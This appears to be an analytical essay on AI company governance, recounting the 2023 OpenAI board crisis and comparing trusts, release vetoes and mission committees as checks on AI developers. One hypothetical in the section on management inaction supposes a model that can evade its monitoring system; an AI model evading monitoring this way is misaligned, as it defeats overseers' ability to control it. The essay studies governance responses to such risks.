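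Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, described a similar problem with a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the committee, and that she did not think he was telling the truth. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, who gave a different account, and she made sure the model went through the review.

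One of the directors' complaints was about the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. They were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned it, though he said he did not benefit from it.

Altman disputes the charge of dishonesty. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. No court has decided whose account is right. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The testimony is still better evidence than press interviews.

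### The memo

The independent directors discussed Altman with Sutskever and asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, who later testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever used a disappearing email and did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he knew of them.

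Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever heard the GPT-4 Turbo story from Murati and never asked Kwon about it. At his deposition he admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but did not know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

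Toner's seat on the board was also uncertain. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic. He testified that he and Altman had discussed asking her to leave, and that he had supported the idea at least once. Because the nonprofit's directors could remove one another, a chief executive who won over enough of them could get rid of a critic.

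### The five days

*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document on Thursday 16 November dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision on Friday. Their statement (OpenAI, 2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned in protest and that the board had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors.

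On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that management was "pushing toward resolution and clarity", according to a memo that Fortune (2023) quoted. That weekend the directors also spoke with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He said the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner has publicly denied arranging the call and disputed that the other directors supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute.

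The directors were also negotiating over Altman's return. Altman texted Murati on Sunday that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on a "configuration". Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it would not work. Murati had by then moved to rehire Altman. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and announced that it "firmly stands by its decision".

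Accounts differ on how hard Altman fought his dismissal. He has claimed he was going to accept it until others resisted, but thezvi writes in *OpenAI #16* that the New Yorker's later reporting gives a different picture. Altman did text Murati in the early hours of Monday that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team, and he offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Employees had begun signing a letter that called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and warned that the signatories "may choose to resign" and follow Altman to Microsoft (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). Tech Monitor reported an early count of 505 signatures from a staff of 700. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed,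 according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter. Sutskever signed it too, three days after he and his colleagues announced the dismissal. He also wrote, "I never intended to harm OpenAI" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

The employees also complained that the board had said letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition transcript, executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her putting it even more directly than that. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think these were extreme enough.

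After Sutskever changed sides, three of the four remaining directors still opposed Altman's return, so they kept their majority. Investors and employees could not vote them out. The three nevertheless agreed to a settlement on Tuesday 21 November. Altman came back as chief executive without a board seat, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer's seat, according to the messages to staff that OpenAI published. In his message, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

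### The outside review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024 but not the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) noted.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons. The directors had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.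 They had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

The finding about safety is compatible with the stories about skipped approvals. The directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them, some of which concerned safety reviews, but they did not claim that a particular model was too dangerous to release. Murati made a similar distinction at the trial, where she described her concerns as "completely management related".

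The summary warrants some caution because the two directors who supervised the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and outsiders cannot check the findings against the full report. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was her impression that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers' independence.

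Altman rejoined the board after the review, along with three new directors. The board also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could give future directors the kind of information their predecessors got from Murati's screenshots.

### Why a board with full power gave way

The directors controlled a company whose value depended heavily on employees who were free to leave. When several hundred employees resign together, they usually have to find jobs separately and lose their team. Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's employees could instead move as a group and keep the same leaders.

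The offer also weakened Toner's argument about the mission. A safety-minded board might let its company collapse to stop dangerous work, but OpenAI's researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, which had no nonprofit over it. The directors would have kept control of what remained of OpenAI but lost any influence over the people building the technology.

The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Many held equity in OpenAI and were waiting to sell some of it to investors led by Thrive Capital. TIME put the company's valuation at more than $80 billion and wrote that the dismissal seemed likely to sink it. An employee with equity worth $1 million at the sale price could have ended up with a stake in a company whose staff had left. But that employee would also have lost money by moving to Microsoft, so the best outcome was for the threat to succeed without anyone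 leaving. Nobody knows how many of the 747 would have left.

Equity does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity. Many employees probably also believed in Altman, or saw no reason for what the board had done.

The board had explained very little to employees. Sutskever had not expected them to "feel strongly either way", so he saw no need to win them over. The directors might have explained more, but their best evidence came through Murati, and releasing it would have exposed her. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati had no interest in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Murati had wanted the board to make the decision legitimate before she would serve as interim chief executive. Toner thought Murati didn't realize that her own support would have made it legitimate.

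Murati gave a different account. Robertson and colleagues reported her testimony that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both accounts may be accurate. Murati, the board's chosen successor, would not defend a decision that her evidence had helped to produce, and the board had not investigated enough to defend it without her.

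The directors also came under personal pressure. In December 2023, Toner said that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

The form of control explains only part of what happened. Any mission body at OpenAI would have faced the same staff, share sale and offer from Microsoft. A different board with the same powers could have held an inquiry and given more than a one-sentence explanation. A different form could still have changed who made the decision, what they knew at the time, and what the mission body lost when it failed.

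### Under a phased majority

No AI company with one of the other three forms has been through a revolt like this, so the comparison has to be hypothetical. Suppose OpenAI had the same people and problems, but a separate trust was gaining board seats in stages, as Anthropic's did.

While the trust held a minority of seats, its directors could have dismissed Altman only with votes from other directors. Anthropic's Trust was at this first stage in November 2023 and did not fill its seat until May 2024, when it elected the technology executive Jay Kreps, according to TIME. Trustees with no director of their own on the board might not have heard the complaints about Altman unless an employee or a director had approached them.

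Once the trust's directors held a majority, they could have dismissed Altman without other directors' votes, unless the charter required a larger majority. The same employee letter and offer from Microsoft would presumably have followed, and the directors might well have given way again.

The settlement could have been quite different, however. The directors who dismissed Altman were themselves the mission body, so when three of them left, control of the nonprofit passed to people acceptable to him. If the directors had answered to separate trustees, the trustees could have chosen successors for any who resigned. Altman might still have returned, but to a board that the mission body had picked. Employees could have demanded that the trustees resign too, but that would have been harder to justify, because the trustees would not have made the decision to dismiss him and could have offered an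 inquiry and new directors as a compromise.

A trust would also have protected a critic like Toner, because only the trust, not Altman and his allies on the board, could have removed her. And the trust could have filled its vacant seats itself, so a run of departures would have been less likely to decide whether Altman's critics had a majority. But a chief executive who knows when the trust will gain its majority can prepare for that date, for example by seeking the other directors' support.

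### Under a veto over releases

A veto over releases would not have applied to Altman's dismissal, but the trust's two directors could still have voted on it. If they had been Toner and McCauley, they would have needed D'Angelo and Sutskever for a majority of the six-member board, as they did in reality. The dismissal would probably have led to the same revolt.

The veto might have mattered a year earlier. For each episode that directors complained about, the table compares a release veto like the longer specimen clause with a mission committee that has the SSC's present powers.

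| Episode | Veto over releases | Mission committee |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launched without notice to the board | Probably not triggered, because the model was below any likely danger threshold | Could have delayed the launch if it had known |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements, one approved | Triggered if they materially increased the model's capabilities or weakened its safeguards | Could have checked the approvals and required more tests |
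| GPT-4 tested in India | Triggered if the clause covered partners | Could have acted if its authority extended to Microsoft's tests |
| Alleged attempt to skip review of GPT-4 Turbo | Triggered if the model met the threshold, whatever the lawyers advised | Could have insisted on a review |
| Ownership of the Startup Fund | Not triggered | Outside its subject |

The release of ChatGPT is the hardest case for a veto. ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI already offered similar models to developers, so a clause about dangerous capabilities would not have applied, although ChatGPT became OpenAI's most important product. The trustees could have reviewed the release if their veto covered every new product, but they would also have received many trivial requests. Even then, they might have had no good reason to refuse. The directors complained mainly that nobody had told them, and a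 right to advance notice would have dealt with that.

A veto would have changed the evidence Altman had to provide for the GPT-4 enhancements. He could tell the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three, and they had no immediate reason to check. A trust whose written consent he needed could have asked for the safety board's decisions and seen that it had approved only one. If the company had submitted a false request, the trust would have had written proof. A few such documents would have given a later board a stronger case than a memo built from screenshots.

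In the India test, even a clause that covered partners would have bound only OpenAI. Unless OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a matching promise, the trust could have complained to OpenAI about the test but could not have stopped Microsoft from running it.

The pressure on the trust would also have been weaker. A refusal to approve one GPT-4 feature would not have removed a popular leader or endangered the share sale, and it is hard to imagine 747 people threatening to resign over it. The trust would only have had to withhold its signature, whereas the directors had to find a new chief executive and keep the company running that weekend. A long series of refusals might have turned employees and investors against the trust, but it could have chosen which refusals were worth that risk. The power to refuse approval would not have helped with the Startup Fund, or with the complaint that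 Altman set his executives against one another.

### Under a mission committee

The Deployment Safety Board provides a little evidence about committees. It differed importantly from a mission committee because it belonged to the companies whose models it reviewed, and the directors heard about at least some of its decisions from Altman. If the testimony is right, Microsoft tested one model without the board's approval, and an executive had to intervene to ensure it reviewed another. Toner said its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Its authority depended on other people sending it models and reporting its conclusions honestly.

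A committee like the SSC, inside the nonprofit, could have required the company to send it every decision of the Deployment Safety Board directly. It would then have discovered the missing GPT-4 approvals itself, and could have delayed the features until the review was complete. Like a veto, a delay would probably not have provoked a staff revolt.

The committee would have had less power over the dispute about Altman's honesty, because it could not have dismissed him. He could also have argued, in line with WilmerHale's later findings, that a breakdown of trust was not a safety matter. But false statements about safety approvals surely would be, and the committee could have investigated those. It could have interviewed Kwon and the others whom Sutskever never questioned, and asked Altman for his side. That would have given the directors something closer to the full inquiry that WilmerHale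 found missing. The inquiry might have cleared Altman on some points, or led Murati to defend the decision in public.

Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he feared this kind of openness. A formal investigation takes time and is hard to hide, so Altman could have used that time to gather support among directors, investors and staff. If the directors had then dismissed him on the committee's advice, Microsoft could still have made its offer. The directors would have had better evidence when they faced the same threat, but it is uncertain how many employees it would have persuaded.

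### Could it have happened at Anthropic?

During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME. Dario Amodei was more cautious in 2024, telling the magazine that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder for something like that to happen".

A spokesperson had given a more specific answer about two weeks after Altman's dismissal. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, the spokesperson said that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President" and that this would still be true once it had appointed three of the five directors.

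That was an accurate description of the trustees' own powers, but Anthropic's board can dismiss a chief executive, and the trustees were due to choose most of the board. Three directors who had lost confidence in Amodei could have dismissed him, as four directors dismissed Altman, unless dismissal was on the confidential list of matters that needed a 61% majority. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap "Yes, I think we could" when asked whether she could see the same thing happening there.

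Amodei's claim holds up better than Israel's. In November 2023 the Trust had no appointees on Anthropic's board, so they could not have led a dismissal. Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, also had a duty to weigh stockholders' interests. They could still have dismissed a chief executive who misled them, but they would have had more reason to consider the financial damage first, and perhaps to talk to major investors. But by the spring of 2026 the Trust's appointees were a majority of the board, and for some months they probably had the votes to dismiss Amodei. Israel's assurance may never have been true, and it was not true by then.

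Dismissing a chief executive became harder again when Anthropic went public, because the three directors whom the Trust can freely replace need a fourth vote. Israel's claim is therefore more accurate than when he made it, but the reason should worry anyone who wants the Trust to be able to deal with a dishonest chief executive.

The Trust's design offers less protection against the second half of the OpenAI crisis, when staff and investors reversed the decision. Anthropic's employees hold equity and could leave, and another large technology company could offer to hire them. A dismissed founder would also have an option that Altman lacked, because founders and employees can apparently overrule the Trust with their votes. The trustees could therefore lose their powers in a dispute that began with a board vote, even if they had taken no part in it.

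## How quickly can each form decide?

OpenAI's directors announced Altman's dismissal the day after they signed it, but Sutskever had been considering a change of chief executive for at least a year. Speed therefore depends on whether one measures the time a mission body needs to learn of a problem, to stop a dangerous activity, or to change who is in charge. A form that is quick at one of these can be slow at another.

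Company law does little to help a mission body learn of problems sooner. As of 2024, Anthropic had committed to reporting to its board and the Trust every quarter on how it was carrying out its safety policy, and to reporting substantial failures sooner. If staff did not recognise a problem as substantial, the trustees might not hear of it for three months. A veto helps because the company has to come to the trust before it acts. The other forms depend on reports or on someone asking the right question.

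### The shortest legal times

A Delaware board can act at a meeting or by written consent. The bylaws set the notice for a special meeting, often 24 hours, and directors can attend by phone or video. Every director must sign a written consent, so a chief executive who sits on the board can stop the others from using one to dismiss him.

Unless the charter forbids it, stockholders can act by written consent with only the votes they would need to pass the decision at a meeting. A mission body that owns the only share of its class can therefore replace a director immediately by signing one document. If the charter forbids written consent, the mission body may have to wait for a stockholder meeting, which needs at least ten days' notice. Many listed companies forbid written consent for ordinary stockholders, so a careful drafter would exempt the mission body's class.

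Filling a vacancy can be just as quick. By default, the remaining directors elected by a class can fill that class's empty seat, even if only one is left. Anthropic's seventh seat is different because the nominating committee must agree. If the committee has no deadline, the seat can stay empty indefinitely.

The times below assume a day's notice for every meeting and a replacement who is ready to serve.

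| Form | Stop a release | Dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Full appointment power | One day if the directors agree, about three if the mission body must replace them first | The same |
| Phased majority, early stage | One day with other directors' votes, otherwise impossible | The same |
| Phased majority, final stage | As for full appointment power, if the trust can freely replace a majority | The same |
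| Minority seats with a veto | At once, if the release still needs consent | One day with other directors' votes, otherwise impossible |
| Mission committee | One day, or a few hours if every member signs | Only the board can do this |

The founders' control of Anthropic would take much longer to end. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic* (2026), an account of the final prospectus, the process normally starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. The company then waits another 450 days before taking back the Class F share. Founder LLC could therefore keep its majority in elections for three of the seven directors for about a year and a half after most of the founders had gone.

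### Why extra consents slow change

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of such arrangements in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Tsebelis calls the set of outcomes that could replace the status quo its winset. Suppose the status quo is $s$, player $i$ likes outcome $x_i$ best, and every player prefers outcomes closer to its own favourite. If all of them must agree, the winset is

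$$W(s) = \{\,y : |y - x_i| < |s - x_i| \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

Each new player adds a condition, so the winset can shrink or stay the same but never grow.

For example, suppose a company tests every model for four weeks before release. Its directors would like ten weeks, so they prefer anything between four and 16 weeks to the present rule. If only the directors have to agree, they can choose ten. If the founders must also agree and would like three weeks, they prefer only periods between two and four weeks to the present rule. No change suits both groups, so the company keeps testing for four weeks.

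The same thing would happen if the company started from any period between three and ten weeks, and the result doesn't depend on whether four weeks is ample or far too short. Also requiring the consent of investors who wanted six weeks would change nothing, because they would accept any change that both the founders and the directors accepted. Requiring another party's consent makes change harder only when that party wants something sufficiently different from what the others want.

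The OpenAI Foundation's approval rights protect the mission article of the company's charter from investors who might want to weaken it, but they would also make it harder to repair the article if it were badly drafted.

Tsebelis's theory predicts which changes are possible, but not how long they take. In practice, each additional party whose consent is required also adds delay, because it needs notice, evidence and time to decide, and may hold out for a concession. It therefore matters which decisions require more than one party's consent. If the board and a trust must both approve a release, either can keep a dangerous model from customers, but if both must approve halting a release, either can keep that model on sale.

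### Deadlock, silence and deadlines

Deadlock occurs when no proposal can win all the approvals it needs. The status quo then continues, so whoever prefers it has little reason to compromise. A tie on Anthropic's board would cause deadlock unless someone has a casting vote.

A deadline can limit how long the company waits, but the outcome may depend on how the rules treat silence. Suppose a trust has four trustees, decides by majority, and must answer a request to release a model within ten days. If the trustees split two to two, the company can release the model on day 11 if silence counts as consent, but not if it counts as refusal. The rule also affects negotiations before the deadline, because the side that will win by default can simply wait.

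Anthropic's founders have a different rule for their own disagreements. According to Libnanews, if the members of Founder LLC cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes cast, subject to a quorum. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split three to three over a board candidate who won 70% of the Class A votes, the candidate would also receive 70% of the Class F votes. This would give founders a reason to agree among themselves if they did not want public investors to settle the matter.

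Delaware's Court of Chancery may appoint a custodian to break a board deadlock that stockholders cannot end and that threatens the company with irreparable injury. But this remedy is meant to rescue the business, and the court is unlikely to appoint a custodian before a release planned for next week.

### How long Anthropic's seats stayed empty

Anthropic's Trust has often taken months to do things it could legally do in a day. It began in 2023 with a full set of five trustees. Most of the dates below are when Anthropic announced a change.

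| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves | 3 |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| 21 January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson have finished their terms | 3 |
| 9 July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| 21 October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

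The Trust therefore seems to have had at least one empty seat since December 2023. Two were empty after Christiano left, and one stayed empty for at least 21 months. Cuéllar served for about seven months before he became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reported. Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News.

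The Trust was also slow to choose directors. It could already elect one in late 2023, according to TheWrap, but did not appoint one, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. It was due to gain a second seat that July and a third in November, but its next new director, Reed Hastings, did not join until May 2025. Chris Liddell followed on 13 February 2026, apparently as another of the Trust's choices, and Vas Narasimhan on 14 April. The Trust's seats were not necessarily empty in the meantime, because directors already on the board may have occupied some of them.

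Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's directors a board majority, which lasted 38 days, until Kreps left on 22 May. His seat was still empty in early October, more than four months later.

None of these vacancies arose in an emergency, and trustees who take months to find a good director may be doing their job well. Appointing new trustees can also take time, because the existing trustees choose them in consultation with the company (Anthropic, 2026). But a trust with no candidate ready cannot replace a director in a day, even if it has the power to. It could prepare by keeping a list of vetted candidates who would serve at short notice.

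### Ten days to a release

In a hypothetical case, a PBC with seven directors plans to release a model on day 10. On day 1, a test suggests that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Management tells the directors and the mission body on day 2, but still wants to release the model because it believes a new filter will solve the problem. Every meeting requires a day's notice.

The table compares four versions of the company. In the first, a nonprofit appoints the whole board, and most of the directors side with management. In the second, a trust has the powers of Anthropic's Trust, so it can freely replace three directors but not the seventh, who also sides with management. In the third, a trust appoints two directors and has a veto over releases. In the fourth, a mission committee can halt a release, as OpenAI's SSC can.

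| Day | Full appointment power | Phased majority | Minority seats with a veto | Mission committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The chair calls a board meeting | The chair calls a board meeting | The trust withholds consent and requests the full results | The committee's chair calls a meeting |
| 3 | The board refuses to halt the release; the nonprofit calls its own meeting | The board refuses by four votes to three | Trustees question the people who ran the test | The committee halts the release |
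| 4 | The nonprofit replaces the directors who refused | The trust asks the nominating committee to let it remove the seventh director | The trust asks for a test of the new filter | The committee orders a test of the new filter |
| 5 | The new board halts the release | The committee refuses | The release remains blocked | The halt remains in force |
| 6–9 | The board has the filter tested | The trust's directors try to win a fourth vote | If management prepares to go ahead anyway, the trust goes to court | The committee reviews the results |
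| 10 | No release unless the board approves | The release goes ahead unless another director has changed sides | No release unless the trust consents | No release unless the committee lifts the halt |

If the first company's directors had agreed with the nonprofit, they could have halted the release on day 3. A trust with a phased majority could act as quickly as the nonprofit if it could freely replace four directors.

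The results change if management tells nobody until day 8. The nonprofit's directors can still meet on day 9 and halt the release, but if they refuse, a replacement board cannot vote until day 11. The mission committee can meet on day 9, or act on day 8 if every member signs. The delay does not affect the veto trust's power to stop the release if the trust has not yet consented. If it consented before the test, it can stop the release only if it attached a suitable condition to its consent.

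### When management does nothing

Suppose instead that the company has no release planned but already uses the model to write its own software. On day 1, a test shows that the model can evade the system that monitors it. Management leaves the model running and gives the monitoring team no extra staff. An employee tells the mission body on day 2.

Under full appointment power, the board can meet on day 3, suspend the model and assign more people to monitoring. If the directors refuse, the nonprofit can replace them on day 4, and the new board can give the same orders on day 5. If the chief executive ignores the orders, the board can dismiss him and name an interim successor on day 6. Finding a permanent one would probably take months.

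With a phased majority like Anthropic's, the trust's three directors can propose the same measures on day 3, but the model keeps running unless a fourth director votes with them, and they could spend the rest of the ten days trying to persuade one.

A mission committee can order a suspension on day 3 if its authority covers internal use, though it is uncertain whether the SSC's does. By day 4 it can check whether management has obeyed. It cannot dismiss an executive who disobeys, so by day 5 it may have to ask the board or the mission body that created it to act.

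The veto trust has no request to refuse on day 2, and may still have none on day 10. Its two directors can raise the matter on day 3, but they need two more votes. If the next release is six months away, a threat to block it gives management little reason to hurry. Even a veto that covers internal use helps only if the company needs consent for a new use, or if the trust attached conditions when it approved the current use.

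## Which forms best resist capture?

An employee who reports a danger to the mission body needs someone there who still wants to act on it. Capture removes that willingness but leaves the legal powers in place. A person or group with an interest in the company can bring it about by:

- choosing the mission body's members, or influencing the choice;
- paying them, giving them shares or offering them jobs;
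- controlling what they learn;
- threatening the company's survival if they act;
- rewriting the rules that give them power.

Even if everyone acts in good faith, trustees who hear about the company mainly from executives they like may come to see its problems as the executives do.

### Investors and managers

Investors usually want their shares to rise in value. They can withhold capital, vote and sue, but they seldom know much about a particular AI model. Founders and managers may also want to get rich, but many care at least as much about keeping control of their work. They decide most of what the mission body hears, and employees are more likely to follow them than to follow investors.

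A structure that keeps investors out can leave founders with fewer people to answer to. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, Anthropic told investors that its structure could hinder unwanted mergers and attempts to remove directors by stockholder vote. Outside investors are therefore unlikely to capture the Trust, but they can't help it much either. If a chief executive misled both the trustees and the investors, and both wanted a new one, the investors still could not replace any of the three directors whom stockholders elect unless the founders agreed.

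Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The pledge weakens the financial motive for a risky release, though a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes they support. Even with the pledge, a founder who sincerely believes that Anthropic is the most careful developer may resist a pause because he thinks it would help less careful ones.

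At OpenAI in November 2023, managers, employees and Microsoft all wanted Altman back. A mission body has a better chance of prevailing when these groups disagree, because it can then find an ally among them.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit choose their own successors, so the settlement that brought Altman back also shaped every later appointment. Of the six directors who served in the autumn of 2023, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo are on the OpenAI Foundation's board today. The board's other nine members joined during or after the crisis. The last column gives the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain listed in September 2026, before Christiano joined.

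| Director | Joined | Background | Votes on the company's board? | Commercial tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | 2023 | Technology executive | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 2024 | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | 2024 | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | 2024 | Retired general | Yes | None listed |
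| Zico Kolter | 2024 | Machine learning professor | No, observer | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 2025 | Investor | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | Yes | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Yes | BNY is a customer |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI alignment researcher | No, observer | Not assessed |

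Larry Summers and Fidji Simo also joined after the crisis but have since left.

Several of these appointments coincided with changes in OpenAI's finances. Ogunlesi, also a senior executive at the investment firm BlackRock, joined while the company was considering a move from nonprofit to for-profit status, as The Verge Today's *OpenAI adds BlackRock executive to its board* notes. When Vélez and Vince joined, the OpenAI Foundation stressed their experience running global institutions and their philanthropy. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointment to a possible stock market listing in 2027.

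Not For Private Gain also lists ties for the two directors who predate the crisis. Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers, and D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. Six of the nine voting members of the company's board have such ties, which vary widely in strength. BNY is a large bank for which OpenAI is one supplier among many, whereas Sierra builds its main product with OpenAI's models. These ties don't break the rule that most of the company's directors must be independent, because the board decides who counts as independent and only Altman is an employee or manager.

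The larger problem is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also vote on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company they are supposed to supervise. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the attorneys general gave the Foundation one year from the recapitalization of 28 October 2025 to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, including the chair of the SSC. Kolter was the first, and Christiano became the second on 9 September 2026, before the deadline.

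The Foundation did so without removing anyone from the company's board. OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggested that an existing director would give up a company seat. Instead, the Foundation added Christiano to its own board only. Seven weeks earlier, it had appointed Vélez and Vince to both boards. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors served on both boards in June, and nine of eleven did in September. The attorneys general set no maximum for directors who serve on both boards, so the Foundation could appoint more of them without breaking its promise.

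OpenAI says the overlap is meant to "avoid fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit. A director who sits on the company's board sees its plans early and can question its executives, whereas a separate nonprofit board might know so little that it approves whatever the company proposes. Separate boards can also spend years in conflict, as the boards of Ben & Jerry's and Unilever did.

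The critics object that directors cannot supervise themselves. Suppose the company's board approves a release that Kolter and Christiano consider reckless, and they ask the Foundation to replace the directors responsible. They need six votes out of eleven, so at least four people on the company's board would have to vote to remove themselves or their colleagues. Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties to each, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver it. The group also asks whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

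Kolter's role weakens OpenAI's argument, because he sees the company's board papers but has no vote on its board and no duty to its stockholders. If most of the Foundation's directors had the same role, they would still get nearly all of the information and would have much less of a conflict of interest. The Foundation would then have to find other people to run the company, but it already has the power to appoint them.

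The Foundation is also more exposed to threats against the company than the old nonprofit was. At September 2026 prices, a revolt that cut the value of its shares by a quarter would cost it about $50 billion. Its approval rights protect it better against a change in the rules, but anyone who captured its board would control those rights too.

### How Anthropic's trustees are chosen

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, after a year of searching and interviews. The trustees now elect their own successors "in consultation with" the company, as Anthropic put it in January 2026. The company can therefore still give its views on each new appointment, but it has no vote.

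The trustees serve one-year terms and need their colleagues' votes to stay on. This makes it easy to drop a trustee who has grown too close to management, but it also lets a captured majority easily drop a critic. Central banks usually protect their officials from this kind of pressure with long terms. A governor of the US Federal Reserve, for example, can serve for 14 years.

Neither the Trust nor its trustees have a financial stake in Anthropic, so on this point the Trust is much better protected than the OpenAI Foundation. The remaining financial risk is future employment. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, moved from the Trust to a senior post at Anthropic. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a similar post has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. A rule against joining Anthropic within, say, two years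 of leaving the Trust would remove that reason.

Critics and supporters also disagree about what trustees need to know. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. But thezvi doubts that the Trust is an AI safety body, and its membership supports that doubt. Christiano left in 2024, and none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety research.

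If trustees cannot judge a safety evaluation themselves, they have to rely on someone who can, and the most readily available experts work for Anthropic. Management could then mislead the trustees without hiding anything, by presenting a worrying result as a minor one.

However, the trustees' main job is to choose directors, not to evaluate models. In 2023, Anthropic expected them to stay out of everyday decisions and focus on long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks. People who have run large institutions may be better than researchers at judging a board, and their reputations don't depend on Anthropic. AI safety is a small field where many experts have worked together. Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI alongside several of Anthropic's founders. Trustees drawn only from this field might understand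 the evidence well but still find it hard to confront old colleagues.

One or two trustees with technical knowledge would probably be enough to tell the others when to worry, and the Trust still has an empty seat. The Trust can also ask Anthropic for resources, which it could use to hire outside advisers.

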